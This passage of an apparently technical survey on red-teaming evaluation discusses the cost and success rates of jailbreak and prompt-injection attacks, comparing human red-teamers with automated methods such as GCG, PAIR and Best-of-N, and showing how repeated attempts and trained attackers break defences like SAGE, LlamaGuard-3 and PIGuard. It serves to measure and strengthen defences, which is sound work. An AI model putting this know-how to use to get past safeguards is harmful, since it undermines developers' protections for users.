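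A rough correction removes the puzzle. If *a* is the success rate, *t* the average time of a success, and every failed request takes one person the full 30 minutes, the time per broken request is

$$t + \frac{1-a}{a}\times 30$$

| Defence | ASR | Minutes per success | Estimated minutes per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERTA | 87.9% | 12.6 | 17 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 17.3 | 27 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 16.5 | 29 |
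| RR | 51.7% | 13.9 | 42 |

Each broken request cost more when the defence was harder to break. These estimates leave out the reviewers' time and any second or third red-teamer, but some people may also have given up early.

The difference was much larger in the biology test on RMU. A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, but the red-teamers worked for 240 hours in total on 43 questions. Even if they had recovered every answer, they would have averaged more than five and a half hours per question.

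The search's query counts have the same gap. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 49% of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5 Mini protected by the PIGuard filter, with a median of 82 queries. If a typical success took 82 queries and every failure took 800, the search used about 900 queries per broken scenario. Stopping every search at 200 queries would reduce this to about 300 and probably lose few successes, because the success rate rarely rose much after that point.

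### How the ranking depends on the unit

People used queries more efficiently than the search attack in Nasr and colleagues' competition. GCG is the least efficient, since one run takes about ten thousand times as many evaluations as PAIR needed for a successful jailbreak of GPT-4.

Automated attacks can be much cheaper than human red-teamers. Beyer and colleagues' combination of six jailbreak attacks took about 29 minutes of computation per request, nearly the same as a Scale AI red-teamer's time limit. If the attacks needed only one GPU at $3 an hour, and a red-teamer costs $100 an hour, the automated attempt would cost about $1.50 and the human one $50.

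However, a cheap attempt is worth little if it fails on the same requests every time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, six automated attacks on the circuit-breaker model together succeeded on about 20 of 240 requests, while people succeeded on 124, including at least 104 that the automated attacks had missed. By the estimate above, the human work took about 87 hours, which at $100 an hour is at most $84 per additional request. An evaluator who has already run the automated attacks should compare that with the cost of finding as many new failures by another method, such as a stronger automated attack.

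Nasr and colleagues did not limit their attackers' computation to a realistic budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within 24 hours is not secure in the way a good cipher is. That is the right standard for a worst case. The effort an evaluator spends determines how close their lower bound gets to the worst case, without changing the worst case itself.

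### When a training run pays for itself

Reinforcement learning is expensive at the start and cheap afterwards. Suppose that training costs *F*, the trained attacker then costs *c<sub>r</sub>* per test case, and a search without training costs *c<sub>s</sub>*. If both break the same share of cases, training is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

$$m = \frac{F}{c_s - c_r}$$

For example, suppose training takes 100,000 queries and the trained attacker then makes 10 attempts per case, while a search takes 150 queries per case. Training would use fewer queries overall after about 714 cases. AgentDyn has 560 cases, so this would happen partway through the second target.

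This depends on the attacker still working on targets and tasks it did not train on. Yin and colleagues' final attacker, which transferred to six new models, also worked on AgentDojo without training on it, with an ASR@10 of 29.9% against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker from the previous stage reached 72.5% on AgentDojo against GPT-5.6-Luna. Changing how much Terra reasoned before acting made little difference. Without retraining, the attacker's ASR@10 on AgentDyn was 48.4% at low reasoning effort and 43.6% at high.

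Reusing a trained attacker saves money but can give a looser bound on the target's worst-case vulnerability. On Muse-Spark-1.2, further training more than doubled the attacker's ASR@10, and most of the gain carried over to the next version of the model, so one extra run improved the bounds for both. Whether such a run is affordable depends on the target's price. Yin and colleagues could afford a training stage against Terra but not against the more expensive GPT-5.6-Sol.

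The break-even formula undervalues training if the search cannot reach the same success rate however much is spent on it. In Wallace and colleagues' data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder cases while GPT-Red continued to succeed, so giving GPT-5.5 more tokens was a poor substitute for training. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to generate attacks for training, though this shortens the time it remains useful for measurement.

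Other attackers can also spread their initial effort over many uses. Zou and colleagues' shared GCG suffix could be applied to new requests without further optimization, and a person who has found a good framing can reuse it across scenarios.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

When one test case is attacked repeatedly in the same way, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This formula fails when *p* is an average over cases that differ in difficulty, as Yin and colleagues' prompt-injection results show.

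| Target | Attempts per case | ASR@1 | Predicted if all cases are equally easy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 10 | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5 | 2.9% | 14% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10 | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

The correct calculation applies the formula to each case separately and then takes the average:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

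Suppose an attacker succeeds 36.6% of the time on one case and never on another. Its average success rate is 18.3%, as on Terra. After ten attempts at each, it has almost certainly broken the first case and still hasn't broken the second, so ASR@10 is about 49%, close to what Yin and colleagues observed.

The kind of task explains only a little of the difference. On Terra, the attacker's ASR@1 was 29.2% on code repositories, 17.9% on everyday tasks and 7.9% on shopping. Applying the formula to each group separately lowers the prediction only from 87% to about 80%. Most of the variation must therefore be between cases of the same kind, and further attempts by this attacker would mostly succeed on cases it had already broken.

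Because of this, a success rate per attempt can be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker will achieve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak defences on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. SAGE, which tells the target to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. LlamaGuard-3, a separate filter model, stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 of the 100 requests against SAGE and on 10 against LlamaGuard-3.

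The defences respond differently when the attacker repeats a prompt. In a related test, the attacker sent the filter one fixed prompt per request, 100 times each. The filter let ten prompts through every time, blocked 86 every time and varied on four, so repeating a prompt rarely changed the result. With SAGE, the target writes a new assessment each time, and its output varies at random, so every attempt is another chance for the assessment to be wrong.

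Repeated attempts count as separate attempts only if something varies between them. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their early experiments had sent the same prompt 100 times to a target set to give its most likely reply, so the 100 attempts amounted to one. They recommend counting the distinct replies per request. A low count may mean that attempts were duplicated, although a defence that always returns the same refusal also produces a low count.

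The ranking of attackers can also change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreak attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM beat Best-of-N's random changes, but by 15 attempts the random changes were ahead. At 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the same judge.

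### What a run of failures rules out

When an attacker never succeeds, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on its success rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 3%. Zhang and colleagues give 3.6% for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. The approximation is poor for very small *n*: after ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

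The upper limit on an attacker's success rate applies only to what the evaluator sampled. Yin and colleagues' attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra, which limits its success rate to about 0.17% on average across the 180 cases. Each case was attempted only ten times, so the limit for any single case is still 26%. The attacker could succeed a quarter of the time on one case without pushing the average above 0.17%.

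The rule limits the success rate only of the attacker that was tested, so the earlier limit was correct for the weaker attacker but doesn't apply to a stronger one. After training on Luna and then Terra, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on the same 180 cases in 29.2% of attempts, about 175 times the earlier limit, and broke 58.3% of the cases within ten attempts. These successes still count, even though the attacker had trained on those cases.

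The rule also does not cover people or searches, whose attempts are not independent.

### Forecasting larger budgets

Testing thousands of attempts per case is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results from smaller tests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the Best-of-N attack, fits the curve

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

If ASR@100 is 50% and *b* is 0.3, the success rate would rise to 71% with 1,000 attempts. Curves fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the results of up to 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6%.

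Feng and colleagues derive a similar curve from differences in difficulty between requests. They assume that the success rates *p<sub>i</sub>* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. Its parameter *α* describes how many requests have success rates near zero: the smaller *α* is, the more of them there are and the more slowly extra attempts help. After measuring ASR@*n*, they predict

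$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With an ASR@100 of 60% and an *α* of 0.3, the predicted ASR@1000 is 80%.

The SABER method used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, the attack success rate when each request is attempted 1,000 times. Across 12 combinations of jailbreak attack, target and judge, tested on 159 HarmBench requests, its average error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was about six.

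A simpler method, which applies 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> to each request's observed success rate, was wrong by 12.04 points on average. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. By the rule of three, the true rate for such a request could be as high as 3%, and even a rate of 0.3% would give a 95% chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

SABER's assumption does not suit every attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied a version of it to their attack on SAGE, the curve underestimated the data they had fitted it to. It gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% on three models, where they had measured 67%, 22% and 15%. The attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and only rarely for many others, which their single Beta curve could not represent. They therefore drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

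The measurements at 100 attempts were uncertain when successes were rare. On the model with the lowest success rate, the rate was about 0.2% in both the original experiment and a repeat, but the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8. The repeat ran on different hardware, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to chance, because with only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the number of broken requests depends heavily on how many successes fall on the same request. Forecasts based on such measurements are therefore uncertain too.

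*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that no fixed exponent is correct. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so failed attacks disappear faster as the number of attempts grows, and a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate success in a large one. The model has five parameters. Biroli used it to extrapolate from at most 100 variations of each request to 10,000, on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the prompt's embeddings, which someone typing into a chatbot can't do. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 tests, which fits Biroli's argument but doesn't establish that the model is correct.

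If the attack can never succeed on some requests, forecasts will be too high. Forecasts therefore depend most on the hardest requests, and a small test gives the least information about those.

Yin and colleagues' results on Terra, an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0%, fit two explanations that give different forecasts for 100 attempts. It may be that 45% of cases each break about 40% of the time and the rest never break, in which case the ASR@100 would still be about 45%. A Beta distribution fits the same two numbers but predicts an ASR@100 of about 66%. For Sol, Yin and colleagues also report an ASR@5, which is 5.7%. When fitted to Sol's ASR@1 and ASR@10, the Beta distribution predicts an ASR@5 of 5.9% and the two-group explanation predicts 6.8%. This slightly favours the Beta distribution, but it can't confirm a forecast for 100 attempts.

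An extrapolated success rate is therefore an estimate rather than a lower bound, which requires inputs that made the target fail. A forecast can be too high, as two of SABER's 12 were, and it gives a developer no new attack to examine or defend against. The forecast also includes the judge's false positives, which add up as attempts increase.

These forecasts also assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker doesn't change. Biroli excludes attacks that refine their prompts, such as GCG and PAIR. For Terra, the lower bound demonstrated by this attacker is still 45.0% at ten attempts per case, and only running more attempts or a different attacker can raise it.
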